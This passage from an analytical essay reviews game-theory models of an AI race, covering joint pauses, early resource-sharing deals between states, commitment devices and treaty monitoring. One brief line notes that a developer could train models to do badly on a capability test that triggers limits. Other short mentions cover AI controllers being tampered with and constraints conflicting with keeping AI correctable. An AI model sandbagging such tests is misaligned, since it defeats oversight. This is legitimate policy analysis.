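Hassabis and Amodei described similar preferences at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused, and that Amodei also said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. However, company leaders lose nothing by making such statements, even if they don't mean them.

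*Racing to Ruin*, which Fudenberg and Koh wrote two months before the other paper, reaches a more hopeful result from different assumptions. In its model, a firm that stops can never restart, its rival sees the stop immediately, and the danger ends once both have stopped. When the hazard is high enough that a firm would stop if its rival had stopped, one firm can safely stop first because the other will follow. In the later model, firms can reverse a pause, and a frontier already above the safety threshold stays dangerous while they wait, so a unilateral pause achieves less.

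The result for hazards above 1 also has limits. A leader will slow down at those levels even if its rival never would, but two firms that are level can still be stuck racing, since neither can lower the frontier alone. Fudenberg and Koh also find that a joint race remains possible at every level of danger in a version of the model with hidden capabilities and a looser definition of equilibrium.

### What the cutoffs mean in practice

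The unit of time in this example is arbitrary. If it is five years, a firm's own racing adds about 40 percentage points a year to its profit growth, its rival's racing subtracts about 20, and the cutoffs are hazards of 10 and 20 percent a year. If it is one year, profits grow five times as fast and the cutoffs are five times as high. Firms in a fast-growing industry will therefore accept much more danger before restraint is in their interest.

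Faster safety progress lowers the cutoffs. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.9, they would fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2, because a firm would give up less by keeping to the speed of safety. Faster progress can also lower the effective hazard, since a racing firm outruns safety more slowly, but Fudenberg and Koh prove that the overall effect favours pacing. Safety research therefore looks better here than in the model of Stafford and colleagues. It still cannot guarantee restraint, because when the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above safety, racing remains an equilibrium at some levels of danger even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

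Pacing also has to begin early enough. If the firms have already passed the threshold, they must pause until safety catches up, losing growth while they remain in danger. With a constant hazard of 0.9 above the threshold and a discount rate of 3, two level firms will accept a pause of at most 0.12 units of time, or about seven months if a unit is five years. With a discount rate of 1.5, the limit is about 17 months. If safety is further behind than that, they prefer to keep racing, although they would have kept to the threshold if they had started there.

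### Hidden models

Developers usually have more capable models than they have released. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag, L, between building a model and deploying it. Only deployed models are visible to rivals, earn profits, or cause danger. A firm that secretly starts to race builds a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can respond. The rival can then race too, but it can't eliminate that lead.

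In the middle region, pacing therefore survives only if the lag is short enough. With the same g, α and β, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard above the threshold, the longest tolerable lag is about 0.09 units of time at a hazard of 0.6 and about 0.61 at a hazard of 0.9. If a unit is five years, those lags are about five months and three years. Secrecy is therefore most harmful when the danger is barely large enough to justify restraint. Pacing can survive any lag above the upper cutoff, but no lag is short enough below the lower one. If the parties keep adding computing power during a pause, as in Gan's scenario, the same lag would hide a larger lead each year.

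Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could commit to revealing internal progress, for example by having an outside evaluator work inside the company. Armstrong and colleagues find that knowledge can be dangerous, but the teams in their model choose only once, so they can use information only to decide how much risk to take. Firms that choose repeatedly can also respond to what they learn about their rivals, and the prospect of a quick response discourages cheating.

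The assumption that a model is harmless until its release is doubtful. Fudenberg and Koh themselves cite a 2026 report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, on the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. If internal models can cause a disaster, secret racing is more dangerous for the firm doing it, which gives it some reason to hold back. It is also more dangerous for a rival that doesn't know about it.

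### A moratorium between states

The moratorium model of Roussel and colleagues applies similar reasoning to two states and lets a catastrophe be much worse than losing the race. A state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. A state that pauses gives up speed but removes this risk. Each state values its own safe victory at 1, its rival's safe victory at 1 − W, and a catastrophe at −C. W is the winner's advantage, so the winner takes everything when W = 1. The higher the technological uncertainty, σ, the less a lead or a sprint improves a state's chance of winning.

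Let p be the chance that the rival would win if both states made the same choice. If the rival pauses, a state prefers to pause when

C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − exp(−0.15/σ)) × p − 1.

If the rival races, the state prefers to pause only when

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15) × (exp(0.15/σ) − 1) × p − 1.

These conditions give the following thresholds:

| Situation | A joint pause is stable if C is at least | Both would pause even if the other raced if C is at least |
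|---|---|---|
| Level states, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Level states, W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Level states, W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Leader with an 88% chance, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

In the first row, two evenly matched states will race if they think a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in a stag hunt, and above 8.9 each would pause whatever the other did. A smaller prize or more doubt about the technology lowers both thresholds. In the last row, the leader would join a pause at any positive C, but the laggard, which has less to lose by gambling, would refuse until C reached 3.6.

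The model's "pause" is unusually attractive because it carries no risk and one of the paused states still eventually wins the prize. It is closer to a very careful race than to a halt in development, and a real moratorium would also delay the benefits for both sides. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, citing open letters, opinion polls and government summits. These are evidence of concern, but we cannot tell from them whether any government puts C above 1.6.

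### When the danger is low

These models offer sceptics of slowing down considerable support. Fudenberg and Koh cite the investor Marc Andreessen, Aschenbrenner and the economist Tyler Cowen for versions of the argument that if one developer slows down, a rival will press ahead. In their model, this happens below the lower cutoff, and promises or threats of retaliation between the firms do not change it. Roussel and colleagues likewise predict a race between level states when C is low. A race also need not be reckless. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams that know nothing about capabilities take full precautions once μ is at least en, even though they are all trying to win.

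If the danger is negligible, the sceptics are right that a joint slowdown would collapse and would delay useful technology for no good reason. But the prediction that firms will race is not evidence that racing is safe, because a danger can be low for a firm and high for everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits as the harm from a disaster. On the five-year scale, the firms in their model would race at a hazard of 9 percent a year, which hardly anybody would call negligible if the disaster killed people. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find restraint easier if they took any of the wider losses into account.

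Other critics, including the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, warn that government intervention could mainly protect the firms that already dominate the industry. The models can't settle this because they include no customers or new competitors.

### Doubt and disagreement about the danger

Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms know how the hazard depends on capability. Nobody knows this for AI, and even uncertainty that the firms share can change whether they prefer to race. In the example with a discount rate of 3, suppose the hazard above the threshold is equally likely to be 0 or 1.2. The average is 0.6, which is in the middle region, and a firm that knew the hazard was 0.6 would prefer joint pacing. Pacing is worth 0.4 whatever the hazard is. Racing is worth 0.5 if the hazard is 0 and about 0.31 if it is 1.2, for an average of about 0.406, so the uncertain firm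 prefers to race.

This happens because a firm can lose no more than its profits, while the gain from racing is large if the technology turns out to be safe. A government that thinks the worst case might be extinction could draw the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty.

Disagreement between the parties is a greater obstacle. Suppose A puts the hazard at 1.2 and B puts it at 0.3. By B's estimate, racing is worth about 0.43 and pacing 0.4, so B races. If the two are level, A cannot reduce the danger by holding back, so it races as well, and by its own estimate it gets about 0.31 instead of 0.4. The less worried party thus decides the outcome for both, so any agreement has to satisfy it. If the estimates were 0.9 and 0.6, both would prefer joint pacing, but the less worried party would tolerate a lag of only five months, while the other would tolerate three years.

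A can try to persuade B with evidence, but B has some reason to be suspicious, since A would benefit if B slowed down, whatever A believed. A could also offer B something in return for slowing down. *The IAEA Solution* models a self-enforcing pact in which a laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in exchange.

Even rivals who agree about the danger may not know that they agree. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm suspects the other of being a type that never stops. A rival convinced that the technology was safe would behave the same way. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If it is intermediate, immediate stopping and endless racing are both possible, and if it is high, two rational firms will very probably stop. At intermediate trust, faster detection can tempt each firm to keep going until it has seen the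 other stop, which can destroy the equilibrium in which both stop at once. Even faster detection restores that equilibrium.

Most of these results are for two players. If firms can observe each other perfectly, the argument in *Racing to Ruin* extends to any number of them, because each firm that stops knows the others will see it. But disagreement about the danger becomes a bigger problem as the number of developers grows. If each developer has an independent 10 percent chance of judging the danger too low to justify restraint, the chance that at least one does so is 19 percent with two developers and 65 percent with ten. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls this the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor may determine the outcome. It cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed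 safety concerns.

The survey's total overstates the problem because in these models only the projects at or near the frontier affect the danger. Developers also see much of the same evidence, so when one is too optimistic, others are more likely to be too optimistic as well. A single optimist is therefore less likely to spoil an agreement that everyone else wants, but it is more likely that all the developers will underestimate the danger.

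## Commitments made before the winner is known

Rivals may find it easier to reach an agreement while they are unsure who will win, although uncertainty about the danger can wreck one. Leaders and laggards want different terms, but rivals who don't know which they will be have reason to accept terms they would find tolerable in either position.

The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan applied this reasoning to constitutions in *The Reason of Rules* (1985). People who choose a general rule can't foresee how it will affect their own share, which widens the range of rules that everyone could accept, according to *Rules for Non-Radicals*, Econlib's review of the book. Buchanan's standard example, according to the review, was liability for accidents. Hardly anybody knows whether they will cause the next accident or suffer from it, so people can come close to agreeing on a rule. Their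 ignorance is real, whereas the philosopher John Rawls asked people to imagine a "veil of ignorance" that hides their place in society.

Young (1989), in *The politics of international regime formation*, asked why states set up joint rules for some cross-border problems but not for others that look similar. Part of his answer is a "veil of uncertainty". States agree more easily on rules that will last long and cover many cases, because they can't tell whom those rules will favour. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) models this idea formally. In the model, states that follow a shared signal, much as drivers follow a traffic light, do better than they would on their own, and none gains by ignoring the signal.

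Rivals in AI know more about their chances than drivers do. A government knows roughly what share of the world's advanced chips it has, for example, and that will affect its guess about who would win.

### What an early deal is worth

Forethought illustrates the argument with an example in which the United States and China each hold 10 units of resources. Without a deal, one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage and end up with 10,000 units, and the other will fall to 1. Both value resources logarithmically, so every tenfold increase is worth the same to them. If the utility of r units is log₁₀ r, 1 unit is worth 0, 10 units are worth 1, and 10,000 are worth 4.

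If the United States wins with probability p, its expected utility without a deal is 4p + 0 × (1 − p), or 4p. The guaranteed amount with the same utility is 10^(4p) units. For China, it is 10^(4(1 − p)). At even odds both equal 10², so the gamble is worth 100 guaranteed units to each side, while an even split would give each 5,000.

The utility of 5,000 units is about 3.70, so the United States prefers an even split as long as 4p is at most 3.70, or its odds of winning are at most 92.5 percent. By the same calculation, China prefers an even split as long as American odds are at least 7.5 percent. Outside that range (Forethought rounds it to 8 and 92 percent), some uneven split still suits both countries, but they gain less from it.

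| American odds of winning | Least the United States would accept | Least China would accept | Left over to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

Waiting for better information reduces the expected gain from a deal. Suppose the odds are even today, and next year's evidence will move the American odds of winning to either 90 or 10 percent. The surplus is 9,800 units now and will be 6,016 next year whichever way the evidence points. Forethought proves that the expected surplus never grows with waiting, as long as both sides update rationally on the same evidence. A leader may still want to hold out for better terms, but the laggard can offer it a larger share for signing early and still benefit. That assumes they don't spend years haggling, which is a risk because, at even odds, any split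 that gives each side more than 1 percent beats the gamble.

The result depends heavily on the logarithm. A government that valued every unit equally would value the gamble at 5,000.5 units and see no reason to share. With square-root utility, which lies between the two, the gamble is worth about 2,550 units, and both sides prefer an even split only if each has between about a 30 and 70 percent chance of winning. Diminishing returns are plausible for a government that cares about its people's comfort, but less so for one that wants its ideology to prevail everywhere.

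With logarithmic utility, rivals can be very overconfident and still reach a deal. If each side believed it had a 90 percent chance of winning, each would demand only 3,981 units, and both could have that. If the two are equally confident, a deal is impossible only when each puts its chances above 92.5 percent. With square-root utility, the limit is about 70 percent, which seems a much more ordinary degree of overconfidence.

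### Why the loser would not believe the winner

All this explains why both sides would sign, but not why the winner would keep the agreement. Once the United States, say, knows it has won, it can have 10,000 units instead of the promised 5,000, and China has nothing left to threaten it with. China can foresee this before it signs.

Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) traces preventive war to the same difficulty. In a made-up example, A is rising, B is declining, and they have 100 units a year to divide for six years. B has a 60 percent chance of winning a war in the first year but only a 20 percent chance after that. War destroys a fifth of each year's units from then on, and the winner keeps the rest.

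| Course of events | B's total | A's total |
|---|---|---|
| War in the first year | 288 | 192 |
| An equal split every year | 300 | 300 |
| Peace, with B taking everything in the first year | At most 280 | At least 320 |

Both prefer the equal split to war. But from the second year A could expect 320 of the remaining 500 units by fighting (0.8 × 400), so it will no longer accept 250. Peace would therefore give B at most 280 units, all 100 from the first year and 180 from the next five. B expects 288 from fighting now, so it attacks at once.

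B attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once A is stronger, not because it expects A to attack later. Neither side has misjudged the other's strength or motives, so better intelligence wouldn't prevent this war. Even if A sincerely promised equal shares, B would have no reason to rely on that promise.

The general condition in *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) is that bargaining breaks down when power shifts in one period by more than the amount peace would save. In the example, the amount A can secure by fighting rises from 192 to 320, a shift of 128, while war would destroy only 120. For very patient states that bargain indefinitely, the condition is Δ > d/(1 − d), where Δ is the rise in A's chance of victory and d is the fraction that war destroys.

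If war destroys a fifth, a shift of more than 25 percentage points leads to war. If it destroys half, no shift is large enough. A full nuclear war would probably destroy more than half, so on this model even a state that was falling behind fast would not start one deliberately. Sabotage is less destructive. If it destroyed 5 percent, a shift of just over 5 points would make it tempting, but only if it settled the contest for good, as war does in the model. It might not, because a state that loses a data centre can build another.

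The rising side can sometimes solve the problem by limiting its own rise. If A's chance of victory grew from 40 to only 70 percent, A could secure no more than 280 of the later 500 units by fighting. B could then get up to 320 from peace, so it would not attack, and A would end up with at least 280 instead of 192. Fearon notes that the old European practice of "compensation", by which a state that gained territory allowed its rivals to gain some too, had this effect. Slower AI development might therefore make the leader safer even if AI carried no risk of accidents.

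Fearon's example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders feared the growth of Russian power. Russia could have promised not to exploit its future strength in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced the promise. He doubts that this fear was enough to cause the war, but thinks it made German leaders more willing to risk one. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies his analysis to superintelligence and argues that there is a significant risk of war before one state builds it.

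While the odds are even, neither side is in B's position. The danger grows when evidence starts to show that one side is more likely to win, and the surplus from a deal shrinks at the same time.

In Forethought's example, however, the logarithmic utility that makes the deal attractive also weakens the incentive to cheat, because taking everything raises the winner's utility only from 3.70 to 4. The winner would be deterred by a chance of more than about 7.5 percent that the attempt would fail and leave it with 1 unit, or by a penalty that destroyed more than half of what it ended up with. A fully decisive advantage by definition rules out such a failure, so a promise needs some device, set up in advance, that creates either the risk of failure or the penalty.

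### Conditional promises, deposits and the windfall clause

A conditional commitment is a promise to restrain oneself as long as named others do the same. It protects a party from being the only one to hold back, which is the main obstacle to cooperation in a stag hunt. The AI companies' matching pledges of 2026 roughly take this form. But two parties can both keep such promises without either ever starting to hold back, so they need a common starting date, or a treaty that takes effect once enough parties have signed. Each party must also be able to check that the others are still holding back. Conditional commitments are of little use after a decisive breakout, because they only free the injured party to resume a race it has already lost.

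Players can make stricter conditional promises by acting through computer programs. In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä describes research on players who choose programs that can read each other's code. One such program cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, both cooperate, and a player who submits anything else against it meets defection. This makes cooperation an equilibrium even in a prisoner's dilemma played once. It requires code that the other side can understand and that the player can't swap afterwards. Governments have no such code, and although AI systems do, Leskelä thinks they may understand each other no better than people do if they remain as messy as today's.

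Rulers once handed over relatives as hostages to guarantee a treaty. The modern version is escrow, in which an independent third party holds a deposit and returns it only if the depositor keeps its word. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, explain why this is better evidence of good faith than spending money. A state that plans to dominate its rivals would gladly spend the money, because it has more to gain than a peaceful state from being left alone until it is ready. A deposit costs a state more if it breaks its promise, because it then doesn't get the deposit back.

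The deposit has to be large compared with the prize, though. In Forethought's example each side has 10 units today, so a state that deposited everything it owned would be risking 10 units to gain 5,000. Patell and Guest suggest a deposit that grows with the economy, or one made up of things that AI can't make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts. If the depositor gets the deposit back on a fixed date, it can wait until the day after to break its commitment. They therefore like the idea of housing AI chips in a jurisdiction over which the owner has little control. The owner could use the chips remotely as long as it kept its commitment, and the host could seize or destroy them if it didn't. But an owner strong enough to crush its rivals might be strong enough to seize the chips before the host could act, and a dishonest host could blackmail an owner that had done nothing wrong.

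Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause for companies in 2020. A company that signs it promises to give away a substantial part of any extremely large profits from AI for the general good, before anybody has a serious prospect of earning them. The threshold might be profits of 1 percent of world output, which is over a trillion dollars a year. A company gives up little by signing while such profits look remote. If the clause took half of everything above that threshold, a company that earned 3 percent of world output would keep 2 percent, making the prize for winning the race a third smaller.

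The clause works only if rivals also sign, auditors can see the profits, and courts can still make the company pay. A company could avoid paying by moving its business to an affiliate, or by spending its revenue on new data centres and reporting little profit. It could also use its lead to gain political power, which the clause doesn't cover. A government that took over the company might ignore the promise. Private deals to share a windfall face a further obstacle because, as Forethought points out, people in most common-law countries generally can't sign away income from a contract that doesn't exist yet.

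### Short terms and joint projects

States can also avoid relying on a single promise. Powell reports Fearon's result about bargaining over territory that adds to its owner's military strength. If each small concession shifts power only slightly, the weaker side makes a long series of concessions and the two never fight. If one concession would shift power sharply, as the loss of a mountain pass might, the weaker side may fight rather than make it.

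An agreement in stages works on the same principle, provided that neither side can get far ahead during any one stage. Forethought suggests a first deal that covers only resources likely to be useful within about 20 years, with a commitment to negotiate the rest later. It cites the Antarctic Treaty, which provided for a review after 30 years. But the side that is stronger at the end of a stage will demand better terms, and if both sides expect this, they may race to get ahead before the deadline. Staging also gives up much of the benefit of signing early, because the later terms are negotiated after the sides know who is ahead. For a government that expects AGI in 2028, a 20-year stage is too long to prevent this, and nobody knows which advance in AI would prove decisive.

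A joint project is meant to prevent any one rival from winning alone. Forethought cites a 2025 proposal by Goldstein and Salib that rival powers develop frontier AI together. Each partner would need access that the other could not cut off, and confidence that the other was not running a second project in secret. A partner that learns enough from the joint work can also leave and take the knowledge with it. Merging other functions makes leaving harder. Early members of the European Union deliberately did this over decades with trade policy and later, in many cases, their currencies.

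Forethought also considers a jointly built armed force strong enough to punish either power. The usual problem with such a force is that whoever captures it wins everything. Forethought hopes that AI controllers designed by both sides and hard to tamper with could solve this problem. Both powers would then have to trust an AI system with their survival, and developers cannot yet guarantee how even much simpler systems will behave.

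### AI systems that bind their owners

A state might instead give up some of its freedom to cheat. In one of Forethought's proposals, each side hands the decision to retaliate to an AI system that will carry out the threat even when that side would rather not. Forethought compares this with the "Dead Hand", an automatic mechanism for nuclear retaliation, but an AI system could answer a small violation with a small response. A state could also install a system that damages the state's assets if the state breaks the terms.

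Patell and Guest call the second idea automatic degradation. Their toy example is a switch that cuts the power to a country's crucial military data centres if that country launches a first strike. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is a partial precedent. Under it, United Nations sanctions would return automatically after a complaint of serious non-compliance unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Patell and Guest also discuss "active shields", weapons that can fire only in response to an attack.

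All these devices have to detect violations correctly while both sides try to fool them. The owner of an active shield could fake an attack to unlock it, and a rival could fake a violation to make the owner's data centres shut down. Devices with simpler limits are harder to fool. For example, a missile that disables itself over a rival's territory only has to track its own location. An emergency override would reduce the harm from false alarms, but a cheat could also use it to escape the commitment.

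The rival must also be able to confirm that the device works and that its owner has no second arsenal that lacks it. Forethought concedes that this raises the original monitoring problem again, one level down. Even a perfect device may not last, because AI systems help build their successors and each generation would have to pass the constraint on to the next. Patell and Guest warn that a constraint nobody could remove would conflict with a basic safety measure, keeping AI systems open to correction. A research system that refused to design weapons could still make discoveries that others turned into weapons.

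Because it is difficult to read a rival's system, Leskelä considers having several parties jointly build a far more capable arbitrator whose only task would be to judge whether the others meant what they promised. Building it might cost more than the deals were worth, and superior capability may not be enough. People have far bigger brains than the worm *C. elegans* but still cannot fully explain how its nervous system of 302 neurons works. Leskelä also points out that credible commitments strengthen threats as well as agreements, since a state that could prove it would keep a treaty could also prove it would follow through on an ultimatum.

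### What a leading state could do to reassure others

Patell and Guest mainly ask how the United States could persuade its rivals that it would not use a decisive advantage to threaten their survival. They call this "restraint", but "reassurance" is clearer here because the issue is how a state uses powerful AI, not how fast it develops it. They want to keep rivals from launching a preventive attack on the United States, and they note that scholars disagree widely about how likely such an attack is.

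Reassurance is difficult for two reasons. A penalty that looks enormous today may look trivial to a state that AI has made vastly richer and stronger. The people in charge may also be replaced, or power may change what they want, so a rival can't infer much from their present good intentions.

Patell and Guest doubt that any single near-term measure would be enough, and propose combining several. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI system should behave. The president could appoint military leaders with a record of caution. At least for weapons that AI produced, the Department of Defense could stop using a secrecy waiver that lets it brief only a handful of senior members of Congress and their staff on its most sensitive programmes. Steady diplomacy would add a little evidence about American intentions,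 although a government can give assurances it doesn't mean, and would help officials find out whether rivals believed those assurances.

They would also give Congress more say over a first strike, but such a law is hard to draft. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was expected to last, more than a week. An attack with AI weapons might involve no soldiers and end within an afternoon. The president can also order covert action and, in extraordinary circumstances, tell only eight congressional leaders.

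American voters might not punish a president who broke a promise to an adversary, especially if the country seemed to gain from it. Some of the measures could backfire, because new rules for AI-derived weapons suggest that such weapons are coming.

In Patell and Guest's formal model, the prospect of breaking a promise deters an aggressive state only if the state would lose at least as much by breaking it as it would gain from domination. They accept that this is very hard to achieve if rivals are certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and would want to abuse it. They are more hopeful about realistic cases, in which rivals doubt several of these things at once.

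Suppose a rival thinks there is an even chance that such an advantage is possible and, if it is, an even chance that the United States would get it. Suppose also that the rival would attack if it thought its chance of being crushed was above 10 percent. To prevent an attack, reassurance would have to bring the perceived chance that the United States would abuse its advantage below 40 percent. If the rival were certain that the advantage was possible and that the United States would get it, that chance would have to fall below 10 percent. Modest measures might be enough in the first case but hardly in the second. They would also have to be in place early, because further progress in AI could remove the doubts that make them sufficient.

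### Signing before anyone understands the stakes

The main objection to early deals, which Forethought takes seriously, is that they bind people before they know enough to choose well. The worry is that people will later find they reasoned poorly even given what they knew when they signed, not that some will be worse off in hindsight, which happens with every insurance contract and is no argument against insurance. In the 1990s, for example, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people sold theirs almost at once for very little, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich.

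A further problem with treaties is that governments sign them on behalf of people who have no say. Forethought defends early deals partly by arguing that they benefit the parties and hurt nobody else. That argument would be hard to make to the rest of the world if the United States and China signed a treaty dividing all future resources between them.

Forethought proposes several safeguards: tests of whether the parties understand what they are signing, independent procedures for cancelling ill-judged deals, caps on how much anyone can stake, and limits on how the winner can use what it gains. The power to cancel conflicts with the need for commitment, because the winner has the most reason to claim that a deal was ill-judged, since it is the one that has to honour it. The parties could agree in advance to let some future AI model decide whether to cancel, but a winner strong enough to ignore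 the deal could also ignore the model's decision.

A cap is more promising. Forethought suggests that individuals might stake no more than 10 percent of their future claims. With the same cap in its great-power example, the winner would keep 9,000 units and give the loser 1,000. If each side had an even chance of winning, it would value this deal as much as a guaranteed 3,000 units or so, compared with 100 for no deal and 5,000 for an even split. The capped deal would secure more than half the benefit of an even split while leaving nine tenths of the resources for later decisions. The winner would also have less reason to cheat. A chance of just over 1 percent that cheating would fail would deter it, compared with 7.5 percent under an even split.

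Like the original figures, these depend on logarithmic utility, and a government that valued every unit equally would still gain nothing from the deal. A capped deal also protects the loser from ruin but not from domination, because the winner would have nine times the loser's resources and could later take the 1,000 units back.

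## Institutions: monitoring, enforcement and terms that can be revised

Most of the promises described so far need someone to check whether the parties are keeping them, judge disputed cases, penalize cheats and change terms that no longer fit. An institution settles in advance how this will be done. If rivals waited until a dispute broke out, they would be arguing about the procedure as well as the facts.

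Suppose inspectors find that 500 chips are missing from a Chinese data centre. Without an agreed procedure, the United States has to decide alone whether this is theft, bad bookkeeping or the start of a breakout, and China doesn't know what explanation the United States would accept. An institution can set a deadline for the explanation, send a second team and specify the consequences if the answer is unsatisfactory. It can do this without any power over the two governments, but if it finds a violation, they have to impose the penalty themselves.

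### Terms for an uncertain future

Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001) argue in *The Rational Design of International Institutions* that states design agreements to suit the kind of uncertainty they face. If they can't see what others are doing, they tend to give a central body the job of collecting information. If they can't tell what others want, they set demanding conditions for membership, so that states with no intention of complying stay out. And if they don't know how the world will change, they write terms they can adjust later.

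One such term is an escape clause, which lets a party suspend its obligations for a time when something unusual happens. It suits temporary shocks. For example, a government under a severe cyberattack might want to train a defensive system that a pause would forbid. Parties will use the clause whenever the rules are inconvenient unless using it has a drawback, such as having to give public notice. Notice is especially valuable in an AI agreement because a rival that announces a suspension gives up the secrecy that makes a breakout dangerous.

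When states are likely to remain unsure who will gain from an agreement, it should run for a limited time and then be renegotiated. Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, tested this idea on a random sample of treaties and found that states were more likely to limit a treaty's duration when they were more uncertain about its future benefits. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. This evidence covers only treaties that governments signed, so it can't show how often flexible terms secure an agreement that would otherwise fail. Each renegotiation also reopens the bargaining that Fearon describes.

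Because the technology is uncertain, an agreement's terms may need to change more often than governments can renegotiate a treaty. Suppose an agreement caps the computation used to train a model, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given system by two-thirds every year. After three years, a developer could stay under the cap and still build a system that would have required 27 times as much computation when the agreement began. A technical committee could lower the cap every year, but the parties would have to decide what happens if the committee can't agree. If the old cap stays in force, the party that most prefers it can block any change. If the cap lapses, the party most eager to race can remove it by refusing every proposal.

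An agreement can also tie its limits to warning signs instead of dates, which helps parties whose forecasts differ by decades. If a limit takes effect only when models pass an agreed test, a government that expects AGI in 2050 gives up little today by accepting it, while one that expects AGI in 2028 still gets the limit when it expects to need it. But the test has to measure the right thing, and a developer could train its models to do badly on it.

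### Treaties that enforce themselves

No court can force a great power to pay a fine, so the parties have to want to stay in the agreement. Scott Barrett's *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) argues that environmental treaties work when their terms make it worthwhile for each country to join and to comply.

In a made-up example, ten countries can each spend 2.5 on cutting pollution, and each country's effort gives all ten a benefit of 1. If everyone takes part, each gets 10 − 2.5, or 7.5. A country that leaves while the others carry on gets 9. The remaining nine could threaten to stop as well, but each would give up 6.5 to punish one country, so the threat is hard to believe. Only a group of three would hold together. If one of the three left, the other two would lose by carrying on, so they would stop.

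Trade restrictions can keep the larger group together. If a country would also lose more than 1.5 in trade by leaving, all ten would stay, provided the members were willing to enforce the restrictions. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals included such restrictions. For AI, members could refuse to sell advanced chips to outsiders. This would hurt outsiders as long as they could not make their own.

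Two leading powers don't face the deserter problem in this form. Both know that if one goes back to racing, the other will usually do the same, provided it notices in time.

### How long a pause can last

Gan asks when two countries could keep an agreement to pause capability research for 36 months while continuing safety research. The analysis starts from the time a follower would need to catch up with a leader that had stopped. The follower advances through its own research and diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader.

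Suppose the follower is 100 points behind and gains 16.7 points a month, 13.3 of them through diffusion and 3.3 through its own research. At that speed it is six months behind. But once the leader halts, there is less and less left to copy, so the follower needs about 12 months to draw level. If G is the gap, a the speed of the follower's own research, and δ the fraction of the gap that diffusion closes each month, the catch-up time is

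(1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a).

This formula holds the follower's research speed constant. But in the full example, both countries keep adding chips during the pause. Computing power doubles every six months, which doubles the pace of research every year, so the catch-up time shrinks. The response window is the catch-up time minus the leader's restart time, and the main example sets the restart time at zero.

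Monitoring deters cheating if inspectors are likely enough to discover a breakout within the window. Each country gets 2.5 from mutual restraint, 3.2 from a successful breakout and 1 from a mutual race. If inspectors discover the breakout in time, the other country restarts and the country that cheated gets only 1. With a chance P of discovery, a country that cheats expects 3.2 − 2.2P, which is no better than restraint once P reaches about 32 percent. If inspectors would discover a breakout at an average rate of m per month, their chance of discovering it within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). To reach 32 percent, m has to be 0.383/w, so halving the window doubles the monitoring needed.

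Both countries must also be willing to pay for monitoring. It costs each of them 27m, and neither will pay more than 1.5 to get a payoff of 2.5 instead of 1. The highest m they will accept is therefore about 0.056, and at that level the shortest window in which they can deter cheating is 6.9 months.

| Month of the pause | Response window in months | Monitoring needed (m) | Value of restraint after paying for monitoring |
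|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

By month 24, inspectors could still deter a breakout, but both countries would rather race than pay for them. The change comes at month 18.9. Gan also varies the assumptions one at a time:

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
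| None | 18.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

Matched safety research doesn't slow down a country that cheats, but it makes the pause safer, which gives both countries more to lose. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it from cheating would be unaffordable at the start of the pause, but would become affordable if monitoring cost half as much.

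In the model, the only penalty for cheating is a return to the race. If the other parties could impose a further penalty worth 1 on a party they caught cheating, the necessary chance of discovery would fall from 32 to 22 percent, and cooperation could last until about month 30 by Gan's formulas.

A short pause can also reduce the need for inspection. In this example, a pause of less than 12 months would end before the follower could catch up, even if it cheated from the first day and nobody noticed. A series of such pauses would be equally safe only if inspectors could confirm at each renewal that nobody had cheated during the previous pause.

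All these dates follow from scenario assumptions. Gan took the main figures for timing and risk from the forecasters behind Plan A, a proposal discussed below, and chose the values of survival and control without any evidence. The finding that the window shrinks is more robust than the dates, because it holds whenever the computing power available to a cheat grows while capabilities stay frozen.

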